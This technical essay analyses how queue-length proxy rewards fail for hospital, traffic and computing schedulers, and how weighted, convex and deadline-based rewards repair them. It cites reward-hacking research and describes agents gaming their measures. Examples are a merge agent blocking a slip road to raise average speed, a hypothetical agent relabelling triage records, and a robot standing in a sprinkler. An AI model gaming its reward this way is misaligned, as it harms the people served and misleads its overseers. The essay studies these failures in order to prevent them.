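Noise alone can cause a regressional failure. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest-scoring option probably scored well partly because of the error, so it is less good than it looks. In the radiologist's pile of scans, for example, only 8 of the 17 labelled urgent really were. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form of failure to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can allow for it.

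In an extremal failure, people or programs push a measure so far that it stops tracking the goal. The motorway merge is an example, because average speed stopped tracking commute time once an agent blocked the slip road.

A causal failure occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' test scores by changing them, without teaching the students anything. Similarly, a hospital that suspends patients from its waiting list for no good reason shortens the list without treating them.

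An adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant count the teacher's case as adversarial if the teacher changes the scores to meet a target set by somebody else. The altered English waiting lists are therefore also adversarial, because the government set the target and hospital staff changed the records.

A trained scheduler is harder to classify. Like the hospitals, it responds to a target that someone else chose, but it has no goal apart from its reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the adversarial category for models that actively manipulate the proxy, which the language models it studied were not capable enough to do. None of the schedulers in the hospital, traffic and cluster studies actively manipulated the proxy either.

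### Failures without a collapse

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship between the goal and the measure. In the clinic where all three treatments take 20 minutes, the count is the same whatever order the patients are treated in, so it has no relationship with A's urgency that could collapse. Choosing patients at random would score as well as a perfectly trained agent. The packet stuck in a quiet line of the network switch is a similar case.

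The 170-day waits on the Theta supercomputer don't fit any of the four mechanisms either. The reward apparently favoured large jobs that had waited a long time, but the agent could not reserve nodes for them.

Missing urgency most closely matches what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, where the goal depends on several factors and the measure reflects only some of them. Depending on how the missing factor varies, it may act like extra noise or cause an extremal failure.

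In the clinic with treatments of 60, 10 and 20 minutes, suppose one patient's waiting minutes carry ten times the weight of the others', and each of the three is equally likely to be that patient. The expected weighted total is then four times the plain total, or 160 for the order B, C, A and 520 for A, B, C, so the count ranks the orders correctly. If the urgent patient is always A, who needs 60 minutes, the weighted totals are 310 for B, C, A and 130 for A, B, C, and the count ranks the orders wrongly.

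Keeping the queue short is a reasonable way to limit average harm if urgency is unrelated to treatment length, but a bad way if urgent patients tend to need much longer treatments.

### Five faults

The cases involve five faults. A measure can treat all items alike, giving the same score whether everyone waits a little or one person waits all day. It can favour short or easy items, or leave some items uncounted. The agent may not have information about how long each item has waited, or may lack an action that would help, such as reserving capacity.

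| Case | Proxy | True objective | Who or what optimised it | Main fault | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-patient clinic | Number waiting | Little harm from delay | Any scheduler that minimises the count | Favours short treatments | Proof |
| Heart-scan laboratory | Weighted number waiting, with idle and overtime penalties | Short waits, especially for punctual patients | Learning agent | Early arrivals uncounted before 5 pm; individual waits not visible | Simulation |
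| Emergency department | Weighted waits of the patients chosen | Prompt care for urgent patients | Learning agent | Patients never chosen are uncounted | Simulation |
| Operating theatres | Value of operations minus squared waits | Prompt operations, above all for emergencies | Learning agent | Waits of patients without an operation are uncounted | Simulation |
| English inpatient list | Number on the list | Prompt treatment in clinical order | Hospital managers and staff | Suspended and reclassified patients are uncounted | Official audit |
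| English 18-month limit | Number waiting over 18 months | Prompt treatment in clinical order | Managers and surgeons | Indifferent to urgency | Survey |
| Network switch | Queue lengths | Every packet gets through | Fixed rule | Indifferent to a packet's age | Proof and simulation |
| Traffic lights | Number of waiting vehicles | Short waits without extreme ones | Learning agent | Indifferent to each vehicle's wait | Simulation |
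| Motorway merge | Average speed | Short commutes | Learning agent | Indifferent to how long a car stands still | Simulation |
| DeepRM cluster | Unfinished jobs, with short ones weighted more | Reasonable waits for jobs of all sizes | Learning agent | Favours short jobs | Simulation |
| Theta supercomputer | Waits, job sizes and nodes in use | Reasonable waits for jobs of all sizes | Learning agent | No way to reserve nodes | Replay of real logs |
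| Language-model servers | Predicted answer length | Short waits without extreme ones | Fixed rule | Favours short requests | Replay of real logs |

Some of these faults did little visible harm. The emergency-department agent treated urgent patients promptly even though its reward didn't count patients the agent never chose. All seven learning agents ran in simulators, including the one that replayed Theta's records. The only direct reports of harm to real patients come from the survey of English consultants, and most of their examples concerned the time limit rather than the length of the list.

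The clearest cases of exploitation are the blocked slip road and the improperly altered waiting lists. In most other rows, the scheduler just followed an ordinary rule or a learned preference in choosing what to serve next, and the measure gave too little weight to the person or job left behind.

Changing the reward can correct indifference, a preference for short items or an incomplete count, but it won't help much if the agent can't observe a long wait or can't do anything about it.

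### What stronger optimisation adds

Missing information becomes more dangerous as a scheduler gets better at maximising its reward. In the clinic with three 20-minute treatments, suppose the staff need one minute before the first treatment to find out who is urgent. If they check, A goes first and the waits are 1, 21 and 41 minutes, a total of 63. If they don't, the total is 60.

If each of A's minutes counts as ten, checking gives a weighted total of 72, while skipping the check gives 240 on average because A's place in the order is then random. A weak scheduler might keep checking, but one that fully minimises the count will skip the check to save three patient-minutes.

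*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a general proof by Wang and Huang that an agent trained on an evaluation with a limited number of dimensions must under-invest in any aspect of quality the evaluation omits.

The option of checking also makes the count hackable. When the staff can choose only among the six orders of treatment, the count ranks them all equally, so it never places a worse order above a better one. Once the staff can also spend a minute on checking, the count ranks the worse plan higher.

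Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that if an agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random with fixed probabilities, a proxy that isn't constant is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. If the agent instead chooses from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, at least one safe proxy always exists that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

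"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates the problem with a robot that earns one point for each room it cleans. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal points never rank a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal points rank cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. A queue count also gives every patient one point, so it can rank a worse outcome above a better one when one patient matters more than two others combined.

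Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, since training may never find the harmful policy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often hacking occurs in small simulated worlds. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, mixed them to create proxies of varying accuracy, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Random rewards are not much like hospital queues, so this figure is weak evidence of how often schedulers would fail.

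They explain this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If this is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise until the policy reaches a face of the solid. To raise the proxy reward further, the policy must then move along the face, which may lower the true reward.

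In a two-dimensional version, suppose a clinic can change its present schedule to save urgent patients u minutes of waiting a day and routine patients r minutes, as long as r + 2u is at most 120. Training first removes idle time, which helps both groups equally. Once the limit is reached, saving urgent patients another minute adds two minutes to routine patients' waiting. The proxy is the total minutes saved, r + u, while the true objective counts each urgent minute ten times, giving r + 10u.

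| Stage of training | Urgent minutes saved | Routine minutes saved | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 40 | 40 | 80 | 440 |
| Further training | 20 | 80 | 100 | 280 |
| Training complete | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the later stages, the agent gains two routine minutes for each urgent minute it gives up. Each exchange raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true objective by 8.

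This example also shows that a count without urgency can be useful. An agent that stopped at the second stage would have helped urgent patients a good deal, because everyone benefits when an empty room is put to use. But the count gave it no incentive to protect them after that, when their interests conflicted with those of routine patients.

The heart-scan agent instead optimised too little. Sun and colleagues also trained an agent for a smaller laboratory with three sonographers and four rooms. Average waits were longer under this agent than under the two simplest hand-written rules. They conclude that the agent struggled to learn a good policy when resources were scarce.

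Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell less for agents with a lower discount factor, which gives less weight to future rewards. But a low discount factor is not always better, because in the heart-scan laboratory it gave the agent little reason to prevent overtime.

### How bad the fall can get

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, optimising the measure does little harm. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores come with worse outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the range between these cases, where further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. By analogy, a queue count should be riskier in an emergency department, where delay may harm a few patients enormously,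 than in a clinic where all patients are similarly urgent.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example of useless optimisation in language models that answer legal questions. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. The model learned to produce the surface features that the proxy rewarded, but its answers did not become more correct.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. When an agent's capabilities are limited, however, even a crude proxy can improve on present performance. Most schedulers are closer to the limited case because they can only decide what goes next. A scheduler that could also edit records or turn patients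 away would have more ways to do harm.

### Omission and exploitation

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes misspecification from hacking. A reward is misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective, regardless of what the agent learns. A queue count that omits urgency is therefore misspecified before training begins.

One test problem used by Laidlaw and colleagues clearly shows how a proxy can be exploited. A simulated robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Although the proxy counts watered tomatoes, the robot can score well without watering them.

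Comparing schedulers of different strengths can help distinguish the two problems. In the merge, only the larger of Pan and colleagues' networks stopped the joining car, so stronger optimisation caused the harm. On Theta, choosing jobs at random produced the same longest wait as the trained agent without reservations, which suggests that too much optimisation was not the cause. In the clinic with equal treatments, A would do no better under an untrained scheduler than under one that had learned to ignore the order of treatment.

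The two problems need different repairs. If an agent exploits a measure that otherwise works, its designers can train it less, keep it close to familiar behaviour or remove the action it misuses. If the measure omits urgency, these steps can't add it, so somebody has to record how urgent each patient is, let the agent see it and include it in the reward.

Adding urgency to the reward also creates a new measure to exploit. If the reward deducts 30 points for each minute that one of the most urgent patients waits and one point for each minute that a routine patient waits, an agent that could edit the triage records would increase its reward by labelling everyone routine.

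## Repairs to the reward and what each costs

The simplest change to the reward is to multiply each patient's waiting minutes by a weight. Keeping an agent close to a reference policy, or letting it reserve capacity for a large job, doesn't change what the reward measures.

### Weights for urgency

With weights, the total in the three-patient clinic is lowest if the clinician sees patients in decreasing order of

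weight ÷ treatment time

This is Smith's rule, which Wayne Smith published in 1956. The swapping argument for shortest-first also proves it, because swapping two neighbouring patients lowers the weighted total exactly when the second has the higher ratio.

B's ratio is 1/10 = 0.1 and C's is 1/20 = 0.05. If A's weight is w, its ratio is w/60, which equals C's at w = 3 and B's at w = 6. Comparing all six orders gives the same thresholds.

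When treatment times are random, the cμ rule serves the same purpose. The clinician treats the class of patients with the highest c × μ, where c is the penalty for each minute one patient waits and μ is the treatment rate for that class, or 1 divided by the average treatment time. The matching reward is a weighted count of waiting patients, such as −(10 × urgent patients waiting + routine patients waiting).

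The rule also applies to language-model servers. *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (2026) proves that the rule minimises total waiting cost in a model that treats requests as a continuous flow. A question about a dangerous dose of medicine might take twice as long to answer as one about a film, but it would still go first if its weight were more than twice as high.

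Somebody has to choose the weights, and setting one slightly too low can severely delay a patient. Suppose A's weight is 5 and a routine patient who needs ten minutes arrives every ten minutes. A's ratio of weight to treatment time is 0.083 and each newcomer's is 0.1. Waiting doesn't raise A's ratio, so A waits until the arrivals stop.

Mistakes in the urgency labels make the weights less useful. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) derives a version of the rule for labels from an error-prone classifier, with weights that allow for its error rates. In the radiologist's pile, 8 of the 17 flagged scans were urgent, as were 2 of the other 83. If an urgent case has a weight of 10 and any other case a weight of 1, a flagged case has an average weight of 5.2 and an unflagged one 1.2. A flagged patient who needs 60 minutes then has a ratio of 0.087, and an unflagged patient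 who needs 10 minutes has a ratio of 0.12 and goes first. If the labels were always correct, the weights would be 10 and 1, and the flagged patient would go first.

Patients who leave before treatment cause another problem. *Stochastic dynamic job scheduling with interruptible setup and processing times* (2025) mentions a variant called the cμ/θ rule, where θ is the rate at which waiting people leave. If two groups have equal weights and treatment times, but patients in one leave after an hour on average and patients in the other after four, the rule gives the more patient group four times the priority. This lowers the total waiting penalty because patients stop adding to it when they leave, just as they do when they are treated. A hospital that cares about people who leave untreated therefore needs a separate penalty for departures.

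Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025) explain in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown* that the cμ rule can also do very badly when waiting makes treatment longer. A long queue then lengthens treatments, which keeps the queue long. They computed a policy that takes this into account and tested it in a simulation of admissions to rehabilitation care, where delays lengthen patients' stays. The policy cut the average wait by 2.5 days compared with the historical average and by almost 11 days compared with first come, first served.

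### Costs that rise faster than the wait

With a fixed weight per minute, the order within a class still does not affect the total. Squaring each wait makes the order matter. In the clinic with 26 patients, the squares add up to 38,800 when the clinician sees patients in order of arrival, but 480,400 when the newest patient always goes first.

Squaring the waits alone doesn't help A, though. The table gives the sum of squared waits for the three-patient clinic, first with equal weights and then with A's squared wait multiplied by ten.

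| Order of treatment | Equal weights | A's square counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| A, C, B | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B, A, C | 5,000 | 5,900 |
| C, A, B | 6,800 | 10,400 |
| B, C, A | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| C, B, A | 1,300 | 9,400 |

Without a weight for urgency, the best order is still B, C, A. With a weight of 10, it is B, A, C, because squaring heavily penalizes keeping B waiting for an hour. A goes first only if the weight exceeds 36, compared with 6 under the plain weighted total. A designer who switches to squares therefore has to reconsider the weights too.

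Van Mieghem's *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (1994) extends the cμ rule to costs like these. The generalised cμ rule replaces the fixed cost c with the cost of the patient's next minute of waiting, which depends on how long they have already waited. For a cost of w × t², where t is the time since arrival, the next minute costs about 2 × w × t. The clinician chooses the class where this cost multiplied by μ is highest, and treats the patient in that class who has waited longest. Van Mieghem shows that oldest-first is the only best order within a class when costs rise in this way and treatment times within the class are alike and unknown in advance.

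In the example with a routine arrival every ten minutes, A would now go in straight after B, because A has waited ten minutes and the newcomer has only just arrived.

Van Mieghem proves that the rule is close to optimal when the server works near full capacity. When the server is less busy, the rule can be short-sighted. When the three-patient clinic opens, nobody has waited yet, so every index is 0 and the rule gives no reason to prefer A.

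Researchers have trained agents on squared waits since the 1990s. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four lifts in a ten-storey building during the afternoon rush. They chose squared waits to keep waiting times low while encouraging fair service. At each moment, the penalty is the sum of the squared waits so far of everyone still waiting. Without discounting, each passenger's total penalty is a third of the cube of their final wait, so doubling a wait multiplies its penalty by eight. The table shows some of their results when all passengers were going down.

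| Controller | Average wait, in seconds | Average squared wait | Waits over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to systems in many buildings | 21.4 | 674 | 1.12% |
| Queue with the longest-waiting passenger first | 19.1 | 534 | 0.89% |
| Search for the fastest way to empty the building | 15.1 | 338 | 0.25% |
| Trained agents, one network per lift | 14.7 | 313 | 0.07% |

Giving priority to the longest-waiting passenger produced more long waits than the trained agents did, probably because the lifts spent more time travelling between distant floors.

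When some passengers also went up, 1.4% waited over a minute with the trained agents, compared with 0.5% with another search-based controller. The agents still had a slightly lower average squared wait, so lowering that average doesn't guarantee fewer waits over a given limit. Crites and Barto had trained the agents only on downward traffic and did not train any on queue length for comparison.

### Charges for missing a deadline

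Suppose urgent patients should wait no more than 15 minutes and routine patients no more than 60, and the agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each patient who waits longer. When the clinic opens, A has already waited 16 minutes, so the penalty for A is unavoidable. B and C have just arrived. Seeing A first would make C wait 70 minutes and add a second penalty, while seeing B and C first would keep the total at 1. The agent therefore leaves A until last, and if routine patients keep arriving, it can leave A waiting indefinitely in order to see them on time.

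A penalty for each minute beyond the limit removes this incentive. If the penalty is 10 points per late minute for A and 1 for the others, the order A, B, C totals 20 points. A is one minute late, which adds 10 points, and C is ten minutes late, which adds another 10. The order B, C, A totals 310 points because A is 31 minutes late.

Van Mieghem's results apply to the per-minute penalty, because each late minute adds at least as much to the total as the one before, but not to the one-off penalty, which jumps at the deadline and stays constant afterwards.

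A charge that starts at the deadline still gives an agent little reason to see patients early, as the 15-week waits for follow-ups in the Nijmegen simulation showed. The generalised cμ rule has a related weakness. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, point out that the rule gives deadline jobs priority only after they are late. They propose looking ahead to what a job will cost after a random further time X:

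index = μ × (average cost per minute at age t + X)

Here t is the job's age, or time since arrival, and X has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which jobs of that class arrive. This mean is larger for a busier class, so the index depends on times further in the future.

Suppose urgent patients incur no penalty for the first hour after arrival and 4 a minute after that until their treatment ends, while routine patients always incur 1 a minute. Treatments average 20 minutes for both classes, and one urgent patient arrives an hour. The look-ahead X then averages 30 minutes. An urgent patient should go ahead of routine ones once the chance that X will carry them past the one-hour deadline reaches one in four, because a quarter of 4 equals the routine penalty of 1. This happens about 18 minutes after arrival. Under the generalised cμ rule, urgent patients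 would not go first until 60 minutes after arrival. If two urgent patients arrived an hour, they would go first from the moment they arrived under the look-ahead index.

Gurushankar, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *LookAhead* that this index is the best of the rules that base a job's priority only on its class and age and never lower it as the job waits. Their proof applies to a single server with random arrivals and treatment times, when one class has a rising cost and the other a constant one.

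In the 2025 simulations, looking ahead lowered costs substantially for jobs with deadlines, but hardly at all when one class's cost per minute rose steadily and the other's rose with the square of its age. If two classes have the same rising cost and the same treatment times, first come, first served is the best policy, but the index favours the class with more arrivals.

### Limits enforced by a price

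Instead of choosing A's weight, a clinic can require urgent patients to wait at most 15 minutes on average and let training find the weight. This is constrained reinforcement learning. The agent still minimises the count, but each urgent waiting minute carries an additional price, which the training program adjusts after each simulated day:

new price = old price + step × (average urgent wait − 15)

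The penalty weight never falls below 0. In the three-patient clinic, it starts at 0 and the agent chooses B, C, A. A waits 30 minutes, so the weight rises. Once it passes 2, each of A's minutes counts more than three times as much as a routine minute, and the agent switches to B, A, C. A then waits 10 minutes, so the weight falls, and the agent eventually switches back to B, C, A.

If this continues, A waits 10 minutes on three days out of four and 30 minutes on the other. The average is 15 minutes, so the policy meets the limit despite the 30-minute waits. A clinic that wants every urgent patient seen within 15 minutes needs a different kind of limit.

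Masking provides one by removing actions that would break the limit. At opening, the program blocks C's 20-minute treatment but allows B's ten-minute one. After B, it blocks C again because A would then wait 30 minutes. An agent that minimises the count under these restrictions chooses B, A, C every day. The waits total 80 minutes, compared with an average of 70 under the penalty. But masking can't help if two urgent patients arrive together and each needs an hour. If that happened every day, the penalty would rise without end.

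*Lagrangian or Lyapunov* (2026) compares ways of adjusting such prices for budgets in wireless networks. One method updates them after each training episode and another after every time slot, while masking separately enforces hard limits. For the episode-based method, the paper proves a bound on the average violation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K episodes, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes. The experiments concern budgets rather than waiting times, so they don't show how well the methods would protect urgent patients.

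### Priority that builds up with waiting

In an accumulating-priority queue, each patient gains points at a rate that depends on urgency, and the clinician next sees whoever has the most. The rule is

priority = rate × time waited

Stanford, Taylor and Ziedins (2013), in *Waiting time distributions in the accumulating priority queue*, credit Leonard Kleinrock with the 1964 idea of letting priority grow with waiting time. If urgent patients gain 10 points a minute and routine patients gain 1, an urgent patient who arrives 45 minutes after a routine one overtakes them five minutes later. A routine patient can't stay behind an endless stream of new urgent arrivals, because each arrival starts at 0.

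This is the generalised cμ rule for squared delay costs in another form. For a cost of w × t², the index is 2 × w × μ × t, which is a fixed rate multiplied by time waited. Everybody in the three-patient clinic therefore starts on 0 points, so A has no advantage at opening. Stanford and colleagues describe an emergency-care simulation that avoids this by giving each class a starting score as well as a rate. The simulation matched what staff did in practice better than fixed priorities did.

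*Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) applies the formula with a separate rate for each combination of triage level and consultation type. In Li and colleagues' tests, accumulating priority never achieved a lower total cost than the look-ahead index, and its cost was often much higher. But Kleinrock aimed to control the ratio between classes' average waits, not to minimise cost.

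The main danger of accumulating priorities comes at high load. *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) shows that as arrivals approach capacity, average waits grow without limit for every class, including the most urgent. Under fixed priorities, this happens only to the lowest class. The paper's formulas give the following average waits for one clinician at 99% load, with three classes of almost equal size, treatments that average ten minutes, and accumulation rates of 3, 2 and 1.

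| Class | Accumulating priority | Fixed priority |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent | 9.2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Middle | 13.7 hours | 45 minutes |
| Least urgent | 27 hours | 49.5 hours |

The average wait over all patients is 16.5 hours under both rules, so the average queue length is also the same. A wider gap between the rates would help the most urgent patients, but near full capacity even their waits would eventually become very long. Lee and Lee's rule combining acuity with weighted wait failed similarly in their overloaded emergency department.

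Oz and colleagues suggest raising the rates of the more urgent classes as load increases, which in effect puts the lowest class last. A hospital can also switch to fixed priorities during a surge. In their simulation of a surge, the queues of all three classes grew until the switch, after which only the lowest class still had a long queue. This protects the more urgent patients by making the least urgent wait longer.

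### The longest waits and the gaps between groups

A designer worried about starvation might train an agent to minimise the longest wait. In the three-patient clinic, the longest wait is 30 minutes if A, the urgent patient, goes last and at least 70 in any other order, so this objective also puts A last. If each minute A waits counts as ten, the longest weighted wait is shortest in the order A, B, C.

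Setting a separate waiting-time limit for each class avoids combining different levels of urgency in one figure. The Canadian triage standards that Stanford and colleagues cite set both a limit and the share of patients who should be seen within it, such as 15 minutes for 95% of level 2 patients and two hours for 80% of level 5 patients. An agent rewarded only for these percentages would have an incentive to neglect patients who are already late, as it would with the one-off late charge, so the reward should also include how late they are.

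Making average waits equal between groups can be worse still. The gap between A's wait and the average for B and C is smallest, at 20 minutes, when C is treated first, followed by A and B in either order. With A's minutes counted ten times, the weighted total is 280 for C, A, B and 320 for C, B, A, compared with 130 for A, B, C. Equal waits make sense for groups with equal medical need, such as patients with the same condition from two districts. Even then, an agent can close the gap by making the group with the shorter wait wait longer. Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn that perfectly equal waits can reduce the number of cars that get through a junction.

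They also tested a reward for fairness between roads:

reward = −(cars waiting) − 0.01 × |main-road cars released ÷ 1.5 − side-road cars released|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The totals build up only while both roads have traffic, and the state includes the difference. Unlike a penalty on unequal queue lengths, this one grows while a single car waits on the side road. The penalty per step rises by 1 for every 150 main-road cars that pass the waiting car. In simulations with surges on the side road, the agent kept the main road's flow steady, and average waits on both roads were shorter than under two fixed rules.

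*The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) compares 12 policies for a simulated emergency department with two groups of patients, using a fairness test based on the patients' longest waits. Some policies that did well on the main objective failed the test. The best policy that passed did so only narrowly, so confirming that it was fair took more simulation than a clear pass would have.

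### When the agent needs to see waiting times

If every minute of waiting carries the same penalty, the time a patient has already waited usually doesn't affect the best decision. Patient A's next minute adds a penalty of 10 whether A has waited five minutes or ninety, and the agent can't change the penalty for earlier minutes. Adding individual waits to the state therefore gives the agent more information, but should rarely change its decisions unless the reward changes too.

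One exception is when the agent can't see how many people are waiting, because the time since the first one arrived then helps it estimate the number. Waits also matter if patients become harder to treat or more likely to leave as time passes.

If the reward penalizes squared waits or lateness, the agent's state must include waiting times, because the next minute's penalty depends on them. If only the reward is changed, the same state can come with very different penalties, as described for the heart-scan laboratory.

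Li and colleagues show that the state can record just the age of the oldest job in each class, rather than every patient, and still represent the costs if arrivals are random at a steady rate and each class is served in order of arrival. For example, if an average of four urgent patients arrive per hour and the first in line arrived an hour ago, about four more should be waiting behind, with their arrival times spread over that hour. The operating-theatre agent's state worked in much the same way.

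Crites and Barto gave their agents the time since each call button was pressed, but not the number of people waiting. Rewards based on estimated waits worked slightly better than rewards based on the true waits from the simulator. Crites and Barto suggest this was because the agents were learning averages anyway. Raeis and Leon-Garcia similarly calculate total waiting time from the sequence of queue lengths while a light is red, so a junction doesn't need a sensor that tracks individual cars.

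When jobs have deadlines, a scheduler has to track how much time each one has left. *Offline Diffusion Policy for Multi-User Delay-Constrained Scheduling* (2025) counts how many of each user's jobs have 0, 1, 2 or more time slots left before they expire. Its system discards jobs that miss their deadline. A hospital can't discard late patients, so it would also need to count them and record how late they are.

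### The case for keeping a simple count

A queue-length reward gives the agent feedback at every step and needs no urgency labels or weights, though Wang and colleagues warn that immediate rewards can lead to a short-sighted policy. To account for urgency across five triage levels, a designer has to choose four relative weights, or nine numbers if each level has its own time limit and lateness penalty. Each choice affects who waits, and there may be little evidence for numbers that look precise.

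More complicated rewards can also be harder to learn from, as Sun and colleagues found with waiting times in the heart-scan laboratory. In LIT's traffic experiment, adding waiting time to the queue-length reward increased average travel time.

These objections apply more to squared waits and lateness penalties than to weights. A weighted count gives feedback as often as a plain one, and the state only has to include the number waiting in each class. The main difficulty is choosing the weights and keeping the class labels accurate. Raeis and Leon-Garcia's formula gives a penalty for squared waits at each step, but these penalties vary much more in size than counts do, so a few long waits can dominate what the agent learns.

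### Testing a repaired reward

Training agents on both rewards in the same simulator would directly test whether a repair is worth its drawbacks. Four versions would separate the effects of reward and state: the plain count and the urgency-aware reward, each with and without individual waiting times in the state. All four should see the number waiting in each urgency class and use the same learning method, discount factor and amount of training, so that differences in results can be attributed to the reward or the waiting times.

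Each version needs several training runs from different random seeds, perhaps ten. The tests should then use the same simulated arrivals and treatment times for every agent, including some hours when more patients arrive than the clinic can handle. The comparison should also include simple rules such as the cμ rule, because an agent that can't match them may be poorly trained.

For each urgency class, the results should give the average wait, the 95th percentile, the longest wait and the share of patients who missed their deadline. Patients should be classed by their true urgency, which is recorded in the simulator, rather than by the labels given to the agent. The results must also include patients still waiting at the end. The simplest way to do this is to stop new arrivals and run the simulation until everyone has been treated. If some patients are never treated under some policies, the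 results should list them separately with their waits so far.

The test also has to be long enough to measure the rare, very long waits. If two urgent patients arrive a day, 200 simulated days include 400 of them, and only 20 have waits above the 95th percentile. The longest wait tends to grow with the length of the test, so every agent needs to be tested for the same number of days.

Suppose the 95th-percentile wait for urgent patients, averaged across training runs, is 40 minutes with the count and 30 with the new reward. If runs range from 25 to 50 minutes under both, ten runs of each are too few to tell whether the repair helped. If every run with the new reward stays below 32 minutes and every run with the count exceeds 37, the new reward probably caused the improvement. The hospital can then compare that improvement with any increase in routine patients' waits.
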